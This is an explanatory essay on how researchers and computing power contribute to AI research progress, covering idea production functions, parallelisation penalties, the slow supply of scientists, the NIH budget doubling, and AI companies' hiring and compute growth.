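# Researchers, computing power and market concentration in AI: what each input adds to research, and who can afford it

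## People and computing power as inputs to research

For most of the history of science, the main input to research was trained people, along with the instruments and materials they needed. Computing power is now a second major input. Engineers use it to simulate aircraft, chemists use it to screen molecules, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works until they have tried it on many chips. A company with capital can buy or rent chips, but people take years to train and are hard to coordinate.

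If a laboratory gets ten times the money, how much faster does it make discoveries, and does it matter whether the money buys people or chips? Increases of that size do happen. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute (computing power) in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At an annual rate, that is about ninety times as much. How much such an increase speeds up discovery depends on what the money buys, how much one more unit of each input adds, and some odd properties of knowledge as a product.

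### Research labour and the three uses of compute

Research labour is the work of choosing problems, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. People used to do all of it, and AI systems now do a growing part. The simplest measure is a headcount. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for instance, counts the people who work in occupations relevant to AI research. But a headcount treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if they were, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and the same doubt applies to AI systems, since a thousand copies of a weak model may never find what one strong model finds. A single number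 for labour is still convenient, but using one means assuming that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one.

Compute is capital in the economist's sense, a durable good used to produce other things. Analysts measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications, which the field counts in "FLOP") or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, they often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At its peak, an H100 performs just under a thousand trillion operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses about two dollars an hour as the going rent for an H100 in 2024. At that price, a million dollars rented about 57 H100s for a year.

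An AI company uses compute in three ways:

- **Training compute** goes into the run that produces a model.
- **Experiment compute** goes into testing research ideas before or outside that final run. It covers trial runs at various scales, and models that the company trains and never releases.
- **Inference compute** runs a finished model, either for customers or as an automated researcher inside the company.

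People usually divide AI compute into training and inference, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. This causes much of the confusion, because "training" may mean the final run or everything that led up to it. For OpenAI's spending in 2024, the two meanings give very different ratios. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took from a press report that the company spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of its $5 billion of research and development compute went into the final runs of released models, or roughly one dollar for every nine spent on other research and development compute. Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers, and the ratios differ because they define training differently. The first follows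 OpenAI's own labels, and outsiders do not know where the company draws the line between training and research. Epoch AI therefore adds the two together and estimates the final runs separately.

Experiments' share of computing power can also differ depending on whether it is measured in dollars or operations. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, but engineers tune a final training run to keep the hardware busier. A dollar of computing power therefore tends to buy fewer operations in experiments than in final training.

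These distinctions matter because "compute is the bottleneck" can mean three different things. A shortage of training compute limits how capable the next model can be. With too little experiment compute, researchers have more ideas than they can test. With too little inference compute, a company can run only a few automated researchers, however good they are. An argument about one shortage may not apply to the others. Tadepalli states that "compute" in that paper means inference compute for automated researchers, and that the model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a lack of training or experiment compute would hold back progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate symbol for each of the three uses of compute.

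Public figures rarely divide compute so cleanly. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. These figures don't break down the research spending any further. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the inference compute that companies devote to their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

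### Average and marginal contributions

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and makes 100 discoveries a year, an average of one per researcher. A 101st researcher might add more or less than that. If the total rises to 100.5, the marginal contribution, meaning what one more unit adds, is half a discovery.

Economists call the ratio of the marginal contribution to the average contribution an elasticity. It is the percentage change in output when an input rises by one per cent and everything else stays fixed, and here it is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as the laboratory grows, ten times as many researchers will make about 3.2 times as many discoveries (the square root of ten). The average researcher will then account for 0.32 discoveries a year, and one more researcher will add 0.16.

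To decide what to buy next, an AI laboratory has to compare what the next dollar would add to its research if spent on chips with what it would add if spent on salaries, and move money towards the better use until the two are equal. Knowing that both inputs are indispensable doesn't help with this decision, even though a laboratory would stop without any chips and, for now, would more or less stop without any researchers.

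If a laboratory manages this, outsiders can infer each input's elasticity from its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues use this to measure the growth of research effort, weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. If compute takes 60 per cent of a research budget and grows by 10 per cent while the other inputs stay the same, research effort grows by about 6 per cent. This method works for small changes, but the effect of a tenfold increase in chips alone depends on how easily chips can replace people.

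### The idea production function

Growth economists tie these pieces together in an idea production function, a formula that links research inputs and existing knowledge to the speed of progress:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its rate of change over time. *A* usually stands for productivity in a whole economy and often for algorithmic efficiency in AI. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, developers can train a model of the same ability with half the compute. The constant δ (delta) only converts units.

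Research effort *R* combines compute *K* and research labour *L*. The simplest formula multiplies them, each raised to a power, as in K^½ × L^½. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a version of it for scientists and "computational capital". The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between the two inputs, which may not be right.

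The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. At 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. Below 1 it less than doubles it, because people working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another. β (beta) is idea difficulty, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate, the form that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses:

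(dA/dt)/A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With β above zero, as most evidence suggests, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement each time technology advances.

Some papers, including Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004) and one by Whitfill and Wu, write φ (phi) for 1 − β. This notation makes it easier to see that "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean two things. When φ is below zero (β above 1), each researcher produces fewer new ideas as knowledge accumulates. Jones compares this to a pond where every catch leaves fewer fish. When φ is between zero and 1, past discoveries help each researcher produce more new ideas, but the stock of knowledge grows faster than each researcher's output, so its percentage growth rate falls. People who disagree about whether research is getting harder are sometimes thinking of these different cases.

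The formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster the laboratory would progress with ten times the money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology in general. This example uses those values with the equal-powers recipe for *R*, constant prices and a budget initially split evenly between people and chips. If the laboratory buys ten times as much of both, progress is about 5.6 times as fast. If it spends all the new money on chips, it has 19 times the chips and the same staff, and progress is only about three times as fast. Neither gain lasts. If both inputs increase tenfold and then stay constant, the growth rate returns to its original level once technology has slightly more than doubled. The particular numbers mean little for any real company, but for any positive β, a one-off increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily, and effort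 must keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

Experiment compute is the *K* in research effort. Inference compute adds to *L* once AI systems can do research. Whitfill and Wu add the number of AI copies that a company can run to its human staff, and the number of copies rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips. Training compute is not part of the formula, but it multiplies the result. Epoch AI defines "effective compute" as training compute times the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data, and more effective compute means a more capable model.

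Technology has no natural unit, as Tadepalli notes, so a value of β means little by itself. If the same progress were measured by the square of *A*, β would be half as large. The ratio of λ to β is more informative, provided one uses a single measure of technology, because it gives the number of doublings of technology that eventually result from a sustained doubling of research effort (about 0.3 with the values above). Trammell (2026) raises a separate problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some steps in research have to wait for others, so no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, yet the formula, taken literally, allows any speed of progress given enough researchers. It is therefore more reliable for a doubling of effort than for a millionfold increase.

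### Why a second copy of a discovery is worth so little

If a chip maker builds a second factory identical to the first, with identical workers and materials, it gets twice as many chips. It does not have to invent the chip again, because any number of factories can use the same design. Jones takes this example from a line of reasoning that goes back to Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change*, the 1990 paper behind much of modern growth theory. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Factories, materials and chips are rival, and so are scientists, who cannot work on two projects at once. A trained AI model is nonrival in one respect and rival in another, since anyone who has the file of its parameters can copy it, but every running copy occupies chips.

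The same property makes research hard to scale. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the firm can repeat what it already does. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce only one discovery, and the second write-up is, in Trammell's phrase, "mostly worthless". Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results, which is one reason to expect λ to fall below 1.

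A discovery costs the same to make whether it serves a thousand customers or a billion. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of the labour, chips and electricity that go into each sale, no revenue would be left to cover the research. Firms therefore need some power over their prices before they will pay for discoveries. They can have this power because technology is what Romer calls "partially excludable", meaning that an owner can use secrecy or patents to limit rivals' use of an idea, but can seldom prevent it completely.

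An AI company's pace of progress depends on the people and chips it can gather and how well they work together. The cost of that progress determines how many firms can afford to stay at the front. Copying can let other firms reach the front for much less than the leader paid, and the resulting competition affects how much each firm is willing to spend on more people and chips.

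## How quickly researchers and computing power can be added

A research budget can double in a year without doubling the amount of research. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) points out that spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. A bigger budget can therefore bring in more people or raise the pay of those already there, and if nobody new is available, all the extra money goes into pay. Likewise, a bigger budget for chips can buy more of them or go into higher prices. Economists call a supply inelastic when its quantity responds little to a higher price, and the short-run supply of scientists is a standard example.

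### Why the supply of researchers responds slowly

An American scientist spends about four years on a first degree and, Romer estimates, another four to eight on a doctorate. A school-leaver who chooses science because of a pay rise today will therefore start work about a decade from now. Many students don't know what scientists earn, so they can't respond to a pay rise at all. Romer had a research assistant request application materials from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering. None supplied the range of its graduates' salaries, even after a reminder, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information in their application packets.

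Universities can also limit how quickly new researchers are trained. When many more students want to study science, a university with a fixed teaching staff may make the courses harder to pass instead of moving posts from other departments. American universities awarded no more undergraduate degrees in engineering in 1995 than in 1981, and the number in computer science was about the same in both years, although the personal computer and the internet had arrived in between.

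Much of what a researcher knows is hard to write down, such as which result to distrust or when to give up on an idea. Students learn it by working beside experienced researchers, so the number of supervisors limits how many people can learn at once. Supervisors take even longer to train than graduates. In the US, scientists can run an independent laboratory with the main grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research. The average age of first-time recipients rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology. It is also hard to move established scientists from other topics. *The Elasticity of Science*, which draws on NIH data, concludes that it takes a lot of money to shift a scientist's work even slightly.

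A country can add researchers most quickly by drawing them from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates American universities awarded each year in the natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 to about 19,000. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to non-citizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. Visa rules limit this route, and some military laboratories hire only citizens. Recruiting fully trained scientists from abroad also doesn't increase the number of scientists worldwide.

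The supply of researchers does respond over a long enough period. Romer reports that the share of American workers employed in research and development rose from about 0.3 per cent in 1950 to 0.8 per cent in the late 1960s. But that took most of two decades, and even during the expansion after 1986, doctorates grew by only about 5 per cent a year.

### What extra government money bought

The economist Austan Goolsbee measured how much of a rise in research spending goes to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he compared the wages of scientists and engineers in a large US household survey with changes in federal research spending. Wages rose with spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended heavily on the military. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which says the data cover 1968 to 1994,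 reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain. This makes it less likely that Goolsbee was only measuring a general rise in engineers' pay.

Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, and that by Goolsbee's estimates this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. If total spending on physicists also rose by 11 per cent, more than half of the extra money went into higher pay, and the amount of work physicists did rose by less than 5 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because private employers hire physicists too.

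Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. According to the paper's summary, "a significant fraction" of the money went into salaries, which Forbes ASAP reported as "most of the money". When the government bids up the wages of electrical engineers, a computer maker with no federal contract has to match them, so it can afford less research.

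In a larger case, Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices and 66 per cent after adjusting for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay. These figures imply that research costs rose by about 6 per cent relative to consumer prices over the five years, so higher prices absorbed only a small part of the money.

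But staff numbers grew much less than the budget. The number of postdocs (researchers with a new doctorate who work in a senior scientist's laboratory) rose by 18 per cent, and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13 per cent. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. Some of the remaining money went into larger grants.

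Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign of a surge in discoveries. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising at the same steady pace as before, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of the country's scientific articles. They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and counts of papers don't measure quality. Most scientists believe that the money did speed up research.

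The trouble that followed is easier to document. Freeman and Van Reenen explain it with a formula that economists normally apply to machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

*K* is the number of working scientists, *I* the number of newly trained scientists who join each year, and δ the share who leave each year. A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5 per cent a year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,300 in five years, it needs between 110 and 122 a year, but once it gets there it needs only 65. Nearly half of the training places the expansion required are then surplus, and the people in them have poor career prospects.

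The NIH went through a harsher version of this. Its budget stopped keeping up with inflation after 2003 and by 2007 bought 10.9 per cent less research than in 2004. Yet applications kept rising, partly because the boom had drawn more people in. The success rate for scientists seeking their first grant fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006.

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that slower growth would have caused less disruption, because doubling the size of an expansion more than doubles the disruption. For example, if disruption grows with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year, opening five at once causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five in total.

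### Hiring at the AI companies

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, few people had helped build a model like it. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February, not all of them researchers. Google and Meta also had experienced teams, but the pool was small, and every company that wanted to catch up had to recruit from it.

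In a bidding war in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). He also promised his new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Chips evidently help attract researchers, so a company short of chips may also find it harder to hire.

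EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's personnel cost $3.15 billion across the whole company in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. That is about $600,000 per employee for six months, using the headcount at the end of September, which was probably higher than the first-half average. Headcount was growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so in Romer's terms, the company added people while the cost of each person roughly doubled. Most of the increase in spending came in shares, though, and their accounting value rises with the company's valuation, so not all of it can be attributed to competition for staff.

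The usual argument for paying one researcher as much as dozens of competent engineers is that compute for experiments is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, and five of them lead to an improvement. Twice as many researchers would propose twice as many experiments, but the laboratory could still run only 100. Someone with the judgement to pick experiments that succeed 10 per cent of the time would double the number of improvements with the same chips. On this view, good judgement becomes more valuable as the compute budget grows, because it affects how well the company uses every chip.

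The argument is plausible, but it has gaps. A longer list of proposals may contain better ones, and an engineer who makes the code run faster frees computing power for more experiments. The pay offers don't prove the argument either, because companies competing for a fixed group of people would bid up their pay even if those people were only slightly better than the next in line. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers also stays the same.

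Even so, individual companies have grown quickly. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026, and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley (2026). Anthropic grew from 300 employees in late 2023 to about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. On average, OpenAI's staff slightly more than doubled each year and Anthropic's nearly tripled. These totals include all staff, such as salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Both companies are still small enough to grow by hiring from the rest of the technology industry, but the field as a whole cannot do so for long without training new people.

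### Computing power per employee

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster still. The company says the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures and the likely mix of chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million, a 17-fold increase in two years. Electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold, and the rest of the increase came from newer chips that do more computing per watt. The last estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

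Dividing these estimates by headcount gives a rough measure of how the balance between the two inputs has changed:

| Company and date | Employees | H100-equivalents | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 770 | 103,000 | about 130 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 4,500 (March 2026) | 1,743,000 | about 390 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about 2,500 (assuming steady growth between known dates) | 1,190,000 | about 470 |

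OpenAI's compute per employee roughly tripled in two years, even though its staff grew nearly sixfold. If it meets its hiring target and its compute quadruples again in 2026, compute per employee will be close to 900. Research compute per employee is much lower, because about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 served customers. OpenAI used a higher share for research and development in 2024, so research compute per employee has probably grown more slowly than the total compute per employee shown in the table.

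An AI company divides its spending between people and equipment very differently from an ordinary laboratory. Romer reported that equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of American universities' research spending in the 1990s, and used the figure to argue that research money mostly pays for people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.84 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it spent on personnel. Goolsbee's findings therefore apply to a smaller part of an AI company's budget, unless the price of compute also rises when demand grows.

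### What limits the growth of compute

The cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. In the same period, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI and part of another, possibly at well above the usual price. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to this spending the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to a loss. A company can get more chips within months, but it pays heavily for them, and some would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

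One advantage of chips over scientists is that they can be switched to new work faster. A different company could start using the xAI data centre as soon as the two sides had agreed on a price, whereas a scientist who changes topic has a lot to relearn.

Adding to the world's total computing power takes longer, because manufacturers have to make the chips and someone has to build and power a place to put them. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents for AI, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes six months or three. Even so, the record for electrical capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, by Epoch AI's count. Better chips account for much of the difference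 between the two rates, and computing capacity would have grown considerably more slowly without them. Electricity and construction have evidently not stopped growth so far.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity chip makers add worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second. That is more than OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

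There are limits on how quickly computing power can be added, but it grows far faster than the supply of trained people. The world adds 150 per cent more computing power each year, while the number of American science doctorates grew by about 5 per cent a year during a period of strong expansion.

OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in compute has come partly from taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. In an Epoch AI example, the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

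Money then becomes the main obstacle. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that pay for it. If the leading developers could no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

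Anthropic is making a milder version of the same bet. Rijo puts its compute commitments at $895 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand, so most of the money will have to come from future customers and investors.

If spending levelled off, the stock of compute would keep growing for some years, by the same formula that Freeman and Van Reenen apply to scientists. Most of the world's AI chips are new, so companies would install far more than they retired, and each new chip would do more than the one it replaced.

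## What an added researcher contributes

A laboratory with plenty of money will eventually have more chips than its researchers can use. The parallelisation penalty, λ, determines how much this shortage of researchers slows progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast, and ten times as many researchers make it 3.16 times as fast. A second hundred researchers then add only 41 per cent as much as the first hundred.

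These figures assume that everything else research needs, including computing power, grows at the same rate as the staff. The λ of 0.5 is a round number for illustration, and published estimates range from about 0.1 to above 1. Economists agree more on why λ should be below 1 than on its value.

### Why progress lags behind headcount

Researchers who work at the same time often try the same thing. Suppose ten teams each pick one of ten equally promising ideas without knowing what the others are picking. On average, they will cover about 6.5 of the ideas. Twenty teams will cover about 8.8, so doubling the number of teams increases coverage by only 35 per cent. Teams could avoid this overlap by announcing their plans, but rivals have good reasons not to. Some of the overlap is useful, because a second team's result helps show whether the first result can be trusted.

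People who divide up work have to keep each other informed, as Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A group of *n* people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for fifty. If every pair needs half an hour a week to talk, each person spends two hours a week talking in a group of five and more than 24 in a group of fifty. Managers avoid this by splitting large groups into small ones that rarely need to talk to each other. Trammell told Epoch AI that people then end up with only a faint idea of how their part fits into the whole. He adds that writing and the internet have made collaboration easier, so λ may change over time.

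Brooks is best known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, and the group finishes only two person-months of work in that time. The five people then have one month to do the remaining seven. Dividing the job again also wastes some of the finished work. Brooks admitted that the rule was an oversimplification, and new people do help if the project has long enough to run.

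Some steps in a research project cannot start until others have finished. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, explain λ with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month. If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, ten times the staff can make the project at most 3.1 times as fast. Even unlimited staff could not make it more than four times as fast.

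Later recruits may also be less able than earlier ones. If a laboratory hires the best people first, and its second hundred researchers are on average 70 per cent as productive as its first hundred, doubling the staff raises output by 70 per cent even if no work is duplicated and no time is lost to meetings. That alone would lower λ to about 0.77.

A whole field can escape some of these limits by starting new projects instead of enlarging old ones. A hundred more chemists, each working on a separate problem, hardly need to talk to one another. Brooks's law describes a single project that is already late, so it is a poor basis for estimating λ for all of science.

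### Crowding and harder ideas

All of these effects come from people working at the same time, or from hiring more of them. They are separate from idea difficulty (β), which depends on how much researchers have already discovered. Suppose 100 people would need ten years to make a certain set of discoveries. If λ is 1, 1,000 people could make them in one year. If λ is 0.5, the 1,000 people would need 3.2 years, which is 3.2 times as many person-years as the smaller group would need. β doesn't affect this comparison, because both groups make the same discoveries.

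A government that wants the most discoveries per salary can therefore avoid the effect of a low λ by employing fewer researchers for longer, but doing so won't help with a high β.

Charles Jones brought idea difficulty into growth theory in 1995. In Romer's model of 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so twice as many researchers should double it. Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in American research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while economic growth had not sped up at all. He kept most of Romer's model but let each percentage improvement become harder as knowledge accumulates. In the long run, this gives

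growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

Jones later worked with three other economists on the best-known measurement of how hard new ideas are to find, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats productivity growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, and estimates that number by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. For the American economy as a whole, it found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains the method and disputes the paper's conclusion.

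The totals could mislead if the economy was spreading its researchers over more and more products, with no more people working on each. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products:

- **Chips.** The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.
- **Crops.** American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate. Research on maize and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009.
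- **Medicine.** Spending on drug research, adjusted for pay, rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of new drugs per unit of research fell by a factor of about five. For cancer, each published clinical trial went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one year in 2006.

According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund found the same decline among German and Chinese firms.

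### How far to trust the decline

Bloom and colleagues define constant research productivity as a constant *percentage* improvement per researcher. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. If a fixed number of plant breeders add two bushels per acre every year, their contribution stays the same in bushels but falls as a percentage as yields rise. This objection matters for chips and crops, but less for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life rather than percentage gains and found that each unit of research produced fewer of them.

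Data on patents pose a more serious challenge. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study of American firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose, and the percentage increase in patents from a 1% increase in research stayed level or rose. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, because legal changes can raise their number even if research stays the same. But the study also found that firms with faster growth in patents had faster growth in output per worker, and that this link stayed fairly steady. If patents still go with higher productivity, their rise is harder to attribute to legal changes alone.

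Both findings could be true if firms' discoveries increasingly replace one another. Trammell describes such an argument by James Bessen and a co-author. A retailer might spend billions on better logistics and win customers from a rival that would have served them almost as well. The research would succeed and raise the retailer's sales, but the economy would gain little. An economist who compares total research with total growth would then conclude that ideas had become harder to find. Trammell isn't sure that Bessen is entirely right. The argument also can't easily explain the results for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which firm wins customers.

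The count of researchers is also open to question. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. Progress in one field also depends on research in others. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't decide how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count. It is well documented that the research cost of each improvement has risen for several technologies, but not how much of the rise comes from harder ideas and how much from crowding or weaker recruits.

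### Why history gives the ratio and not λ alone

Economists usually measure a country's technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In the United States it grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Jones's long-run formula divides the first rate by the second, which gives a λ/β of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.32.

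But the same history fits a λ of 1 with a β of about 3.7, or a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 1.8. Research and technology both grew so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two series, that economists can't tell which pair is right. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so they can't rule out a λ of zero. If they assume that λ is positive, they can estimate the ratio of λ to β much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

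The difference matters to anyone planning a sudden expansion. Suppose research effort doubles overnight and then resumes its usual growth. With the American growth rates, technology will eventually be about 21 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, whichever pair is right. Getting halfway there takes about 11 years if λ is 1 and about 25 if λ is 0.5. A company hoping to overtake a rival in two years needs to know λ, but can't work it out from the long-run record.

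Other economists have estimated λ from differences between firms, industries or countries. The estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* range from 0.1 to 0.85. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled such estimates in a meta-regression, which statistically relates each study's result to its methods, and found an average of only about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort would speed up progress by 15 per cent, and increasing it tenfold would speed up progress by 58 per cent.

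That probably understates what extra people add. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research by labour instead of other resources. Goolsbee's finding that part of any extra spending goes into higher pay could explain this, because studies of budgets count those pay rises as research. Sequeira and Neves also found signs of publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print some results than others. A companion study, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), pooled estimates of how far existing knowledge helps researchers find more. It helps a good deal, though slightly less than in proportion, which puts β above zero but well below the values that Erdil and colleagues found for the whole economy. The studies measure knowledge in different ways, so combining λ from one with β from another would be unreliable.

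### Small teams, large teams and different kinds of people

A laboratory that hires fifty people can put them in one team or in ten teams of five. Ten small teams have 100 pairs of teammates to coordinate, instead of 1,225, but they are more likely to duplicate one another's work.

The choice may also affect what they discover. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on, as though it had replaced that work. Larger teams tended to produce less disruptive work. Papers' disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles as teams grew from one author to fifty. Much of the difference remained when they compared papers by the same scientist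 in teams of different sizes, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain it.

One weakness of the measure is that a long reference list lowers a paper's score, because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references. Large teams also take on work that small ones cannot do, such as building a particle detector. The study is a reason to doubt that a team of fifty does ten times as much as a team of five, but it doesn't show that small teams are better at everything.

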